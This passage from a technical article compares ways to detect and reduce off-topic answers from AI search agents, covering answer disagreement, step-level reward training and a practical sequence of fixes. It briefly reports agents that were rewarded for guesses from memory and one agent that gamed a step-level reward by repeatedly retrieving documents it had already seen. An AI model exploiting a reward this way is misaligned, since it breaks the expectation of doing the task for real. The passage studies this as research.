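One way to score such a method is to average the share of wrong answers it refuses and the share of correct answers it keeps, so that guessing scores 50%. On this measure, disagreement scored 72% for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, compared with 61% for asking the model whether it was sure. On CRAG, another set of factual questions, asking the model scored higher than disagreement (74% against 67%), and refusing when either method flagged the answer scored highest (81%).

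These models answered from memory, and Madhwal and colleagues supplied hand-checked decompositions. If an agent wrote its own plan, its answers could differ for more reasons. A search agent could also give the same off-topic answer twice if both attempts used passages without a year of birth. The method needs at least one extra request to the model and a comparison of the two answers. Disagreement also doesn't reveal the right answer, since both answers were wrong in about two-thirds of the failures that Madhwal and colleagues examined.

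### Training on individual steps

Many search agents learn from a reward for a correct final answer, which gives all wrong answers the same score. Such training should still discourage off-topic answers, because they are never correct, while a guess of the right type occasionally is. But it may just replace some of them with guesses.

Rewarding each step could target the mistake more precisely. In Kim and colleagues' method, PRO-Step, a judge model checks whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. Training tries several possible next steps at each point, and the agent learns to prefer the better ones. Average exact match across five datasets was 34.5%, compared with 32.7% when only the final answer's score determined which steps were better, and 32.0% for Search-R1, which rewards only correct final answers. Search-R1 did slightly better on MuSiQue.

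*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison with less encouraging results. It used the same data and code to train agents with Search-R1's reward, which depends only on the final answer, and with three methods that give credit to individual steps. Rewarding only the final answer worked best in three of five settings. Some of the step-level methods also distorted how the agents searched. One rewarded each search for raising the model's probability of the correct answer, and its agent searched more often but kept retrieving documents it had already seen. None of the three methods used a judge to check the evidence, so these results don't contradict the gain from PRO-Step's judge.

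Missing documents mattered more than the choice of reward. For 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, the standard 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked some of the gold evidence. An agent trained with Search-R1's reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, so training partly rewarded guesses from memory. Adding the missing documents raised average exact match by 2 to 6 points.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds that earlier work on step-level rewards for search agents mostly used datasets that need few searches, such as HotpotQA, rather than ones that need many, such as BrowseComp. The gains may differ on long searches, where a single reward at the end gives the agent less information about which step was wrong.

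### What each measure would do with "Victoria Beckham"

| Measure | Extra work for each question | Would it stop this answer? | What the tests measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' check and repairs | One check, then up to 3*n* + 2 new answers if flagged | Usually, but a wrong year may replace it | Off-topic answers and accuracy |
| Restating the question and answer type | A line or two of text | Possibly | Accuracy, for repetition only |
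| Wu and colleagues' support checks | A check on each intermediate answer and up to three restarts | Not reliably, since a passage may support it | Accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues' final check | One more request to the model | Probably | Accuracy |
| Ji and colleagues' rewriting | One rewrite for most sub-questions | Only if it restores the missing condition | Accuracy and recognising unanswerable questions |
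| Madhwal and colleagues' refusals | At least one more attempt and a comparison | Only if the other attempt gives a different answer | Detection of wrong answers |
| Kim and colleagues' step-level training | None once training is complete | Unknown | Accuracy |

The third column is a judgement from how each method works, except for Gao and colleagues' repairs.

### An order of work

An engineer with an agent that sometimes goes off-topic could proceed as follows:

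1. Label a few hundred answers by hand and keep their traces. If very few are off-topic, work on accuracy in general will probably help more than a special repair.
2. Restate the original question and the expected type before the final answer, and allow the agent to say what it couldn't find. Run the old and new versions on the same questions, and count the answers that each version gets right and the other gets wrong.
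3. Add a check for off-topic answers, but only record its verdicts at first. Simple rules can catch some mismatches without calling a model. *RASER*, for example, sorts questions into types such as dates, counts and yes-or-no questions by rule, although it uses the types to decide whether to search further.
4. When the check flags an answer, have the agent compose once more. If many flags are false alarms, the prompt should ask whether the answer fits the question, because "The answer is not 1974" would force the agent to abandon a correct answer.
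5. If the second answer also fails, compare the plan with the question before replacing any passages. New passages are unlikely to help a plan that never asks for the year, and checking the plan takes only one request.
6. If the plan is sound, search again for the missing fact, with a firm limit. On 14% to 27% of the questions in *RASER*'s tests, depending on the model, none of the search methods produced a correct answer.
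7. If the answer still fails, report what the agent found and what is missing: "David Beckham's wife is Victoria Beckham, but I could not find her year of birth." This is more useful than either a bare name or a guessed year.
8. Label a fresh sample by hand, and report off-topic answers, on-topic but wrong answers, correct answers and refusals separately. Consider training only if the same fault persists, and first make sure that the training questions are answerable from the documents the agent can search.
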